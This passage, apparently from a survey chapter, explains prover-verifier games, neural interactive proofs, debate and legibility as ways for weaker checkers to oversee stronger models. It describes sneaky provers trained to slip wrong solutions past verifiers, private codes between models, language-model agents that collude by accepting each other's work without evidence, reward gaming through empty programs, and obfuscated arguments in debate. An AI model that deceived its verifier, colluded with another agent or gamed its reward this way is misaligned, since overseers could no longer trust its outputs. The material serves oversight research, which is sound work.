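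The bad Nash equilibrium, in which every token is blank, exists here too. Training avoids it because the receiver gets a few "1" tokens from the start, all of them reliable.

A sender that commits first does the opposite. Its strategy accounts for the fact that every extra "1" makes its blanks less convincing, which loses it more on input 0 than it gains on input 1. Anil and colleagues prove that such a sender ends up sending only blanks.

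### Looking for a blue plus

The second task, FindThePlus, is closer to a real search. Each picture is a grid of 10 × 10 red and blue pixels and contains exactly one plus sign, three pixels high and three wide. The receiver has to say whether the plus is blue, and the sender always argues that it is. (One passage in the paper makes red the "yes" colour, but the figures show the sender defending blue.)

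The sender has access to the whole picture. The receiver has four movable windows that each enlarge part of the picture, and it uses the sender's message, a list of 32 numbers, to position them. A linear classifier then turns what the windows show into an answer.

The networks learned to use the message as a set of coordinates. When there was a blue plus, the sender directed a window to it and the receiver answered "yes". When there was no blue plus, the sender directed a window to the patch that looked most like one, and the receiver answered "no". The design makes this protocol fairly easy to find, because the message can affect the answer only by moving the windows.

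Even so, the result widens the range of messages that an adversary can make honest. In the rationalization methods and the Merlin-Arthur classifier, senders had to pick pieces of the input. Here the sender can send any 32 numbers. The receiver could not verify these numbers on their own, but it can check them against the input by looking at the place they indicate.

A pair trained without an adversary could use the same 32 numbers as a private code. For example, the sender could point a window beyond the picture's edge to signal "blue" and at a corner to signal "red". Any other sender could then get a "yes" by pointing beyond the edge.

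To make training on FindThePlus work, Anil and colleagues first taught the sender to classify the pictures itself, for 100 steps and to an accuracy of about 80%. Its early messages were then likely to contain something useful, so the receiver was less likely to start ignoring them, which is how the coordination problem begins. Training the sender this way for too long made the results worse. When the receiver did well for a while, they gave the sender extra updates so that it could look for new weaknesses in the receiver.

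### Attacking a frozen receiver

A receiver that does well during training may not be checking anything. It may instead have learned to recognize a "tell", a habit that gives the sender away. Suppose in the number game the sender sends a real divisor with every composite number and a 1 with every prime. The receiver can reach 100% accuracy without dividing, by accepting anything except 1. A new sender could then get the prime 97 accepted by sending a 7.

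The sender in training will eventually find this trick too, but the receiver can then learn the next tell. Accuracy may stay high throughout training, even though the receiver would be easy to fool at any moment.

Anil and colleagues therefore freeze the receiver and attack it in two ways. In the first, they keep training the sender, for 500 more steps in the erasure channel. In the second, they drop the sender network and adjust each message directly, using a powerful optimizer to make a "yes" as likely as possible. The two attacks correspond to the two orders of play in which the receiver goes first. Training the sender produces a general rule, while optimizing messages lets the attacker choose each input's message separately.

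The experiment compares the receiver from the game with one trained alongside a fully cooperative sender, which always defended the right answer. Both receivers accepted every true input in all the tests. The table shows how many false inputs each rejected.

| Task | Attack | Trained in the game | Trained cooperatively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | New sender | 100% | 0% |
| Erasure channel | Optimized messages | 100% | 0% |
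| FindThePlus | New sender | 100% | 0% |
| FindThePlus | Optimized messages | 99% | 0% |

The paper's tables label these figures "precision", with values from 1.0 down to 0.0, but the captions call them specificity, the share of false inputs that a receiver rejects. Only specificity fits the numbers, because half the inputs were true, so a receiver that said "yes" to everything would have a precision of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.0.

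The cooperative receiver fails in the erasure channel because a cooperative pair can use two of the blank tokens as a private code for 1 and 0. An attacker then only has to send the blank that stands for 1.

The game's high scores depend partly on how the receivers were selected. In the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues trained until the receiver got a perfect score on the frozen test. On FindThePlus, the receiver's performance fluctuated throughout training. The researchers saved the receiver at various points, picked the version that stood up best to optimized messages, and reported the best of four training runs. The results show that the game can produce a robust receiver, but a developer who stopped after a fixed number of steps might get a much weaker one. Selection is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 99% and zero, though.

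Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the optimizers they used for the attack may have missed false proofs that the receiver would accept, which is the same problem as a weak Morgana. The danger is smaller in a game with 16 tokens or a 10 × 10 grid than with messages in ordinary language, where nobody can search more than a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

### When an equilibrium is not a proof

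The theorem about orders of play relies on the flawless rule v*. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) points out that this assumption excludes many proof systems, since complexity theorists usually let the receiver make some errors. They call a proof system valid if its completeness error ε_c and soundness error ε_s add up to less than 1, which means that the receiver must accept every true input more often than any sender can get it to accept a false one. Even if the difference is small, repeating the exchange can then produce a reliable answer.

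If no soundness error is allowed, valid proof systems exist only for problems in the class NP, such as deciding whether a number is composite, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The same limit applies to any receiver that never uses chance, because a valid system with such a receiver can't have any soundness error. Much of the power of interactive proofs comes from letting the receiver act at random and occasionally be wrong.

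Hammond and Adam-Day's Proposition 7 states that once such errors are possible, a valid proof system is no longer guaranteed to be an equilibrium, nor is an equilibrium guaranteed to be a valid proof system.

The paper shows that a valid system need not be an equilibrium, using an example with four inputs, two true and two false, and a receiver that chooses among its rules at random. With an honest sender, the receiver accepts both true inputs every time. On false inputs, no sender can get a "yes" with probability above 5/8, so the system is valid. But on one of the false inputs, the honest sender's message gets a "yes" with probability 3/8, while another message would get one with probability 5/8. The sender gains by switching to that message, so the system is not an equilibrium. This can't happen under a flawless rule, because no message can get a "yes" on a false input.

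This half does little harm, since the receiver's rule is as good after the switch as before. The other half is more serious, because training could reach an equilibrium without producing a valid proof system. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the loss, which is an average over all inputs. A receiver can lower its average loss by doing well on common inputs and badly on rare ones, but a valid proof system requires it to do reasonably well on every input.

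Their numerical example for this half contains an error. On the most common input, the sender could switch to a message that all the receiver's rules accept, so the equilibrium they describe isn't one. The reasoning is sound, however, and a simpler example supports it. Suppose there are three inputs, and the receiver can mix three rules that give the same answer whatever the message:

| Input | Share of inputs | Right answer | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
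|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | No | Yes | No | No |
| B | 20% | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| C | 20% | No | No | No | Yes |

Each rule is wrong about exactly one input. If the receiver uses rules 1 and 3 half the time each, it always accepts B and accepts A and C half the time. This system is valid, with ε_c = 0 and ε_s = ½, and the receiver's average loss is 0.8 bits. If it uses rules 2 and 3 half the time each, it is always right about A, and its average loss falls to 0.4 bits, the lowest it can reach. But it now accepts B, which is true, as often as C, which is false. The two errors add up to 1, and the system isn't valid. A receiver that commits first will still choose this mixture.

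Anil and colleagues' theorem still holds where a flawless rule exists, as it does for composite numbers, the erasure channel and FindThePlus, so Proposition 7 doesn't undermine their experiments. It does limit what the theorem guarantees for harder problems, where the best available receiver will make mistakes.

Hammond and Adam-Day also show how to restore the match for receivers that make errors, by replacing the average with the worst case. The receiver's loss becomes its error rate on the worst true input plus its error rate on the worst false input, and the sender's loss becomes the first error rate minus the second. In the three-input example, the valid mixture now has a loss of ½ and the other mixture a loss of 1, so the valid one is the better choice for the receiver. They prove that, with these losses, a strategy pair is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate verifier-leading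 Stackelberg equilibrium. Their version also lets the sender and receiver exchange several messages.

The worst case is much harder to train on than the average. A network learns from a sample of inputs, and an input missing from the sample can't affect its loss, however badly the receiver would handle it. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest adding another adversary to pick the true and false inputs on which the receiver does worst. For the equivalence to hold, this adversary must be able to produce any possible input, and the researchers must know the right answer for whatever it picks.

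## Prover-verifier games with language models

With language models, the messages in a prover-verifier game can be ordinary English. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had a large model write out solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and a much smaller model judge them. They hoped that solutions a small model can check would also be easy for people to check, a property they call legibility.

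The prover (the sender) proposes its own answer instead of always arguing for "yes". The verifier (the receiver) reads the problem and the whole solution and estimates whether the final answer is right. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns reward when the verifier accepts a right solution in the helpful role or a wrong one in the sneaky role, so the sneaky prover acts as a competing adversary.

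In one of the problems, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The father is therefore 45. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows two of the sneaky prover's attempts. In round 1, the prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9, then claimed that five times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 and reached 75 without another mistake.

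### The training loop

Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had light training on human-written mathematics. In the main experiment, the verifier had used about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. The problems came from GSM, a public collection of grade-school word problems, plus 100,000 similar ones that ChatGPT generated. Kirchner and colleagues split the problems in half so that the prover and verifier never trained on the same one. A program compared the prover's final answer with the known right answer to each problem.

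Training ran for about five rounds, each with two phases:

1. The verifier trains on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. At first these come from the untrained prover, and later rounds mix in solutions from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The verifier stays fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning, with each role equally likely.

Both models go back to their original weights at the start of each round, so only the collection of solutions carries over.

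Let V(x, z) be the verifier's score for solution z to problem x. For a right solution z₊ and a wrong solution z₋ to the same problem, the verifier minimizes

−log σ(V(x, z₊) − V(x, z₋)),

plus a small penalty that keeps the scores near zero. The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the right solution scores 2 points higher, the verifier is 88% sure which of the two is right.

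The prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in one role. Subtracting the batch's average score from each solution's score gives V′. Let a be +1 if the solution fits the role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −1 if it doesn't. The main reward, called signed relative convincingness, is

R = a · V′ if V′ > 0, and R = −1 otherwise.

Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions that score 3, 1, 0 and −2. Subtracting the average of 0.5 gives V′ values of 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −2.5. If the first solution is wrong and the second is right, the rewards are 2.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The last two solutions earn −1 because an unconvincing solution gets that reward whether or not it fits the prover's role.

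Kirchner and colleagues tried two other rewards. Correctness-gated convincingness gives the plain score V to a solution that fits the role and −2 to any other. The score-only reward drops the roles and gives V to every solution, right or wrong.

Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem that closely resembles the one for the original game. A verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exists exactly when the helpful prover always gives a correct solution that the verifier accepts and no prover can get a wrong one accepted. The proof lets provers be any deterministic function and relies on a flawless verifier. They acknowledge that real language models don't match the theory exactly.

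The theorem also defines a solution as correct if its final answer is correct, regardless of the steps before it. A verifier that could solve every problem would therefore satisfy the theorem without reading the steps, so here too the verifier has to be too weak to find the answers on its own.

### Attacks on the trained verifier

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training steps to find wrong solutions that scored well. This might have been a side effect of sharing its weights with the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues therefore froze the verifiers and trained separate sneaky provers against them, with each of the three rewards in turn. With the two role-based rewards, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's answers were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. With the score-only reward, it counted as successful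 when the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

After round 0, no attack succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Two of the three attacks could still fool a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size until round 4. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks far from complete. A failed attack shows that fooling the verifier has become harder, but a longer or different attack might still work.

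The sneaky solutions that succeeded also changed. One high-scoring solution from early in round 1 consisted mostly of musings about the word "lemonade" and why someone would sell it. Later ones usually looked like proper solutions with a single mistake. When GPT-4 graded them in small portions, the average grade rose over the rounds, but the worst portion still contained an obvious flaw.

### When style gives the answer away

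After round 0, most of the correct solutions in the verifier's training data come from the helpful prover and most of the wrong ones from the sneaky prover. If the two provers write differently, the verifier can score well by recognizing which one wrote each solution. The helpful prover's style then becomes a private signal to the verifier that a solution is correct, even though anyone could write a wrong solution in the same style.

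Like the punctuation codes in reviews, such a code loses its value once the adversary copies it. If every right solution opens with the word "First" and the verifier gives higher scores to solutions that do, the sneaky prover is rewarded for opening its wrong solutions the same way.

Kirchner and colleagues looked for this effect by training a very small classifier to distinguish helpful solutions from sneaky ones. They measured how often it ranked a random helpful solution and a random sneaky one in the right order, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score got close to 1 by the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last, by which point any obvious difference in style had disappeared.

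With correctness-gated convincingness, the two provers' styles remained easy to tell apart throughout training. The sneaky prover quickly learned to give wrong answers but was slower to make them convincing. Between rounds 1 and 3, it needed fewer steps to fool the verifier, so the verifier was becoming less robust. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier had learned the styles instead of the mathematics, though poorly chosen training settings, they say, might also explain the result. The sneaky prover therefore has to imitate the helpful one as well as try to fool the verifier.

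In principle, the sneaky prover can copy a code that the helpful prover uses to signal to the verifier, because both roles use the same network. Even a code tied to the answer would fail. If the helpful prover made the number of sentences match the last digit of its answer, the sneaky prover could do the same with a wrong answer. But it can't write a chain of valid steps from the problem to a wrong answer, so it can't fool a verifier that checks the steps.

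Real training may fall short of this, because the small classifier can rule out only differences that are easy to learn. The verifier was larger, so it may have picked up subtler ones.

### A sneaky prover that is too weak

If the sneaky prover is much weaker than the helpful one, the verifier can tell them apart by competence alone. It learns to treat fluent solutions as right and clumsy ones as wrong, so its measured soundness is misleadingly high, as with a weak Morgana in the Merlin-Arthur classifier. Kirchner and colleagues avoid the most obvious version of this problem by using one network for both roles, and they define soundness only against provers of the same kind as the helpful one.

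Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran into a related imbalance in *SPC*. Their sneaky generator makes one correct step in another model's solution wrong, and a critic has to spot the error. Both started as copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Another model checks that the change is harmful by trying to finish the problem several times from each version of the step. The altered step counts only if that model succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the altered version.

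The first generator was weaker than the first critic, and the gap grew after a round of training. Chen and colleagues therefore matched the updated generator against the older critic, which made the games more even and gave the next critic better training data. Over the course of training, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a human-annotated collection of reasoning errors, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%.

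The critic could have learned a code here too, because the wrong steps all came from the generator and the correct ones from other models. But the generator didn't write the errors in ProcessBench, so the critic must have learned more than the generator's style.

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) reverses the roles. A model solves a problem and then receives a critique. If its solution was wrong, a helpful critic points out the error, and if it was right, a misleading critic invents one. The model doesn't know which critic it has and must decide whether to change its answer. This game also needs a misleading critic that can pass for the helpful one, because a model that recognized the misleading critic by its style would know that its first answer was right without rechecking it.

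A test with a weak attack can make a verifier look better than it is. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 defended wrong answers to graduate-level science questions to a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When the prompt also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%), though the difference could be due to chance. Neither model had trained for the game, and the paper warns that the rates don't cover every prover that might adapt to the verifier.

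### Whether people can follow the solutions

A sneaky prover penalizes codes that carry no evidence, but not notation that the verifier can check and people can't read. Legibility to people therefore needs a separate test.

Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 contractors to judge solutions from the helpful prover, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and were not told how they had done. After excluding four people who did no better than chance, the study had 15,983 judgements. The contractors judged solutions from later rounds of training more accurately and more quickly. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge as those the model had written before training, and far more of them were right.

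For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same model on correctness alone. It began solving each problem in several ways within one solution, and later its text became largely unintelligible, though the final answers were still right. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less heavily optimized ones.

The study is good evidence that the game kept the helpful prover's solutions readable, but much weaker evidence that people can resist deception, because the wrong solutions in it were the helpful prover's own mistakes. People saw sneaky solutions only in an earlier pilot, and their accuracy on these fell over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that solutions which fool the small verifier also fool people. But the pilot had only ten participants, and they judged the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could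 also explain the decline.

Training went similarly with verifiers between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size, but it became unstable when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. In that run, one solution to the problem about the age of Shawna's father kept repeating phrases about "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

Training with a verifier as large as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to follow, although the human data for this case also come from the pilot. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. Another possible reason is that a verifier that can solve the problems itself has little need for a clear explanation.

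The results with the score-only reward are another reason not to treat a robust verifier as proof of legibility. This reward generally made verifiers harder to fool, but people's accuracy, again measured in the pilot, didn't change significantly. The models in the main experiment had also already had some training on human-written mathematics, and the game penalized the prover for moving too far from its original behaviour. Some of the readability may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the game. When Kirchner and colleagues repeated the game with models without that training, it followed a similar course, but the human study didn't include those models' solutions.

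### The legibility tax

The game produced readable solutions, but it reached about 60% accuracy on the grade-school problems, compared with about 80% for training on correctness alone. OpenAI describes this as keeping half of the improvement. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost accuracy a legibility tax, and they thought their estimate of it might be too high because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it.

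Later evidence suggests that accuracy and legibility conflict in some cases but not all. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 open models. They gave the first part of each to a much weaker model and measured how often it could finish the problem. More accurate models tended to write reasoning that was somewhat less useful to the weaker model, with a rank correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model but came eleventh for usefulness.

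Roytburg and colleagues go further in their abstract and say that the best-performing models rank lowest for usefulness, but their own ranking doesn't support this. Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were among the four most accurate models and ranked first and third for usefulness. Roytburg and colleagues tested whether reasoning that led to a right answer helps a weaker model, whereas Kirchner and colleagues tested in 2024 whether readers could tell right solutions from wrong ones. Roytburg and colleagues did find that more useful reasoning was easier for weak models to verify in mathematics and logic, though the effect was smaller for questions that depend on facts.

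### Separating the solver from the translator

Kirchner and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the tax, in which one model solves the problem however it likes and a second turns the result into a readable solution. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee put this into practice with four players:

- **The solver** trains on correctness alone and then stays fixed.
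- **The faithful translator** rewrites the solver's solution to convince the verifier, while keeping its final answer.
- **The sneaky translator** gets the solver's solution and the true answer, and argues for a wrong answer. Without the true answer, it would have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.
- **The verifier** learns to tell right answers from wrong ones in both translators' texts.

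The paper's Theorem 1 states that the players are in a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold. Here s(x) is the solver's solution to problem x, τ is the faithful translator and v is the verifier.

- **Faithfulness:** τ(s(x)) always has the same final answer as s(x).
- **Completeness:** whenever that answer is right, v accepts the translation with a score of 1.
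- **Soundness:** v gives a score of 0 to every possible text with a wrong answer.

Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one doesn't require the system to be right every time. If the solver makes a mistake, both translators argue for wrong answers and the verifier must reject both. The proof still assumes that a flawless verifier exists and that the translators can find any text that would fool a flawed one. Faithfulness covers only the final answer, so the translator may invent a new derivation, and a reader can check the answer without learning how the solver found it.

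In the theorem, the faithful translator's objective is always to convince the verifier. But in training, when the solver is wrong, a translation that scores above average loses reward in proportion to its score, although any translation below average gets a flat penalty. This gives the faithful translator some incentive to signal doubt about the solver's answer. Such a signal could become a private code unless the sneaky translator learned to write with equal confidence.

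The experiment used two rounds of training on grade-school problems. The solver and translators started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier from a Qwen2 model with 1.5 billion. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

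The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost, but copying the final answer is easy. It is harder to help a reader catch the 43% of answers that are wrong, and Kim and Lee did not test with people whether the new text does this. They report that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing arguments in the second round.

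The gap between 56.9% and 22.3% probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the two tasks. The ordinary game gave the prover no chance to reason before writing its solution, while the translator could build on the solver's full working. Kim and Lee say this may be another main cause of the lower score. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover reason privately first.

### Training without a sneaky prover

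Some newer systems train models to check answers without using an adversary, and this allows other forms of collusion. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to write programs and to score them in pairs, using test cases to determine which programs work. If both programs in a pair can be wrong, the model may start writing empty programs, because it can easily earn reward for recognizing that they don't work. It may also give every program a score of 0.5, which is never badly wrong but doesn't distinguish working programs from broken ones.

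Singh and colleagues prevent the first problem by using only pairs with at least one working program. For the second, they give no reward unless the score is within 0.2 of the truth, which is 1 if the program works and 0 if it doesn't. With these rules, the model solved 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points more problems on its first attempt than one trained only to write programs. A sneaky prover would have been little help against empty programs, because the model judged them correctly and was earning reward by making its own test easier.

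In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied two language-model agents that check each other's work over ten episodes. Each agent is supposed to accept the other's work only after receiving its complete log. But the logs are usually at least 3,000 characters long, and an agent can send only about 1,000 per episode, so the agents should always reject. Afterwards, they learn whether each verdict matched the quality of the work. The work is right 87% of the time, so an agent that follows the rule is usually told that its verdict was wrong. With Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes.

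Luo and colleagues call this collusion. It involves no private code, but the agents again score well without evidence. A harsher penalty for accepting bad work could stop it, but the penalty would have to rise with the agents' competence. If a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the extra penalty for accepting bad work would have to exceed 11 points when the agents are 87% accurate.

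The proposed solution is to base the reward on the evidence instead of the outcome. With the complete log, a right verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Without the complete log, rejecting earns nothing and accepting loses 1, even if the work was right. After this training, the collusion rate fell to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks. A trained agent also continued to withhold acceptance when paired with an untrained agent that accepted without evidence.

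A program could check whether the log had arrived by comparing two pieces of text, so no adversary was necessary. The same program could confirm that a solution in English had arrived in full, but it could not check whether the steps were valid.

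## Debate between two models before a judge

In debate, the judge hears from two opposing models before deciding, whereas the verifier in a prover-verifier game reads one solution at a time and doesn't know which role the prover was playing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't judge alone. Both debaters receive the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss. The judge is the receiver, and each debater is a competing adversary for the other.

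In one example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this one line of argument until the judge can settle it, so the judge doesn't have to weigh every argument for and against both places. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis that experiments have to test in each setting.

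### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. The judge was first trained to recognize digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke, and it did not change after that. Two debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one pixel each. They could choose pixels to mislead the judge, but they couldn't fake them. The debaters were search programs rather than trained networks, and they tried out 10,000 continuations against the judge before each move.

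In one version, the liar had to name its digit at the start, and the judge chose between the two claimed digits. In the other, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. The table shows how often the judge chose the right digit, averaged over which model moved first.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate, any wrong digit counts | Debate, liar names a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
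| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Committing to a digit hurts the lying debater because it can no longer switch digits to fit the pixels already revealed. It also narrows the judge's choice from ten digits to two. However, the last column counts an image as a win only if the honest debater beats all nine possible lies.

Random pixels are a weak baseline, since an honest sender working alone could also choose better pixels than chance would. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later project on the same kind of game, therefore compares debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. It lets both methods show the judge the same amount of the image.

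The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, in which the judge is a program that has to run quickly. If one model gives the judge a proof to check, the judge can settle the problems in NP. If two debaters with unlimited computing power play perfectly, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger. For example, suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about how many primes there are below a trillion. Alice gives a total for the whole range and for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and after about 40 splits they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some additions and test whether that number is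 prime, and Alice can win only if her original total was right.

### Judges that learn and judges that don't

Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed because training it alongside the debaters would have required knowing the right answers, and debate is supposed to work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

A judge that trains with the debaters can develop a private convention with the honest one. A fixed judge avoids this, but the debaters can still search for weaknesses it already has. In the digit game, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels of the pen stroke, so an honest debater couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

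Systematic mistakes by judges are a bigger problem than random ones, because a vote among several judges can correct random mistakes but not mistakes that every judge makes in the same direction. A debater that benefits from these shared mistakes will keep provoking them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* therefore lists robustness to systematic error and robustness to noise as separate requirements.

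### A code that survives an opponent

One might expect the opponent in a debate to expose any code between the honest debater and a judge in training, as Morgana does in the Merlin-Arthur classifier. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample in which it can't. Each data point is a pair of numbers:

| Class | Data points |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6), (7, 8) |
| B | (3, 2), (5, 4), (7, 6), (9, 8) |

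Merlin and Morgana may each reveal one number from the pair, and Arthur decides after seeing both messages. Every number from 2 to 8 appears once in each class, so on its own it is no evidence for either. (The numbers at the two ends, 1 and 9, do reveal the class, but the code doesn't depend on them.)

Merlin always reveals the smaller number. Arthur, the judge, finds all the pairs that fit what he has been shown and gives the class of the pair with the largest sum. If the pair is (3, 4), Merlin reveals the 3, which fits both (3, 2) and (3, 4). Arthur correctly answers A because (3, 4) has the larger sum. If Morgana says nothing or repeats the 3, his answer stays the same. If she reveals the 4, only (3, 4) fits, and Arthur is right again. He also answers correctly for every other pair, whatever Morgana does.

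Morgana has no good move, because staying silent leaves the code intact and giving the other number completes the evidence. But Merlin's 3 is useless to anyone who doesn't know that Merlin picks the smaller number.

The code fails if Arthur has to decide on each message separately. Morgana can then send just the 4 from (3, 4). The 4 fits both (3, 4) and (5, 4), and Arthur answers B because (5, 4) has the larger sum. Merlin and Arthur can now do no better than an error of one third in both completeness and soundness, so the measured scores are no longer a sign that the messages are good evidence. This is why Wäldchen and colleagues' guarantee covers their game but not debate.

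A fixed judge would also prevent the code. If Arthur had learned beforehand from randomly chosen numbers, seeing the 3 would leave him at 50%, and Merlin would need to reveal the 4 as well to convince him. If the judge already understands the code, Merlin gains nothing by giving the full evidence, even if the rules allow it.

### When rivals bring out the facts

Economists have long studied when a decision-maker can rely on advisers with interests of their own. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed cheap talk from a single adviser. Suppose a project needs between zero and £1 million, with every amount equally likely, and only the adviser knows how much. The funder wants to pay exactly that amount, while the adviser wants the funder to pay £100,000 more. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the payment and the amount it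 wants.

If the funder believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate them all. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser reveals only whether the project needs more or less than £300,000, and the funder pays £650,000 if it needs more and £150,000 if it needs less. The boundary is £300,000 because the adviser would like £400,000 for a project that needs exactly that amount, and £400,000 is equally far from both payments. If the adviser wanted at least £250,000 extra, the funder could learn nothing.

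A debater is a worse adviser still, because it is rewarded for winning whatever the truth is. Suppose Alice and Bob can say anything and the judge can check none of it. They have the same messages and payoffs whether Alice is right or wrong, so they are playing the same game in both cases. In a zero-sum game, best play always leads to the same average result. The judge will therefore side with Alice as often when she is wrong as when she is right, so having two opponents instead of one adviser doesn't help. Irving and colleagues make the same point with a coin toss, which nobody can usefully debate if the coin stays hidden.

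*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) reached a more hopeful result for verifiable messages. It started with a single interested party. If a car's owner can leave pages out of the service book but not forge them, a sceptical buyer can treat every missing page as bad news, which gives the owner a reason to show all but the worst. But the buyer has to know which pages should exist and what the owner is trying to achieve. Competition can remove the need for such a well-informed, sceptical buyer. If the owner leaves out a page about a gearbox problem and a rival seller has a copy of the same book, the rival will produce the page, and even a naive buyer will learn of the problem.

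For competition to work with a naive decision-maker, several conditions have to hold:

- The parties can withhold facts but can't forge them.
- Whenever the decision-maker is about to make a mistake, at least one party would prefer the decision that the full facts support.
- That party has the facts and is able to prove them.
- The decision-maker chooses correctly once the facts are out.

Debate is designed to meet the condition about opposed interests. If one debater defends the right answer and the other a wrong one, the honest debater loses whenever the judge makes a mistake. In the digit experiment, debaters also could not forge evidence, since the pixels were real. Its weakness was that a debater could not show a blank spot as proof.

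Debates in ordinary language consist mostly of unverified claims, but a small amount of checking can help the judge a lot. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people, Alice and Bob, argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. Alice can claim that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. If the spot isn't green, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, the judge has reason to believe Alice. In informal games, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie successfully against an opponent who knew how to play.

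### Flaws that neither side can find

The requirement that the honest party can prove its case turned out to be a serious problem. Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither can find it. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

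One example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is composite, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would need to know roughly where the factors are to say which. If the debate moves on to one of the claims, the dishonest debater can split that range in the same way.

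Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, because people can learn that finding factors is much harder than testing for them. The physics debates worried them more. In those, the dishonest debater chose a supporting claim that was certain to sound reasonable and had about a 50% chance of being true even if the main answer was wrong. The debater argued that this claim implied the answer, then defended it with another claim of the same kind, and kept repeating this. After enough steps, the debater had probably relied on several false claims without knowing which ones were false.

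Honest arguments can look much the same. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of one honest argument, and it already contained around 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim, which they consider unreasonable to expect.

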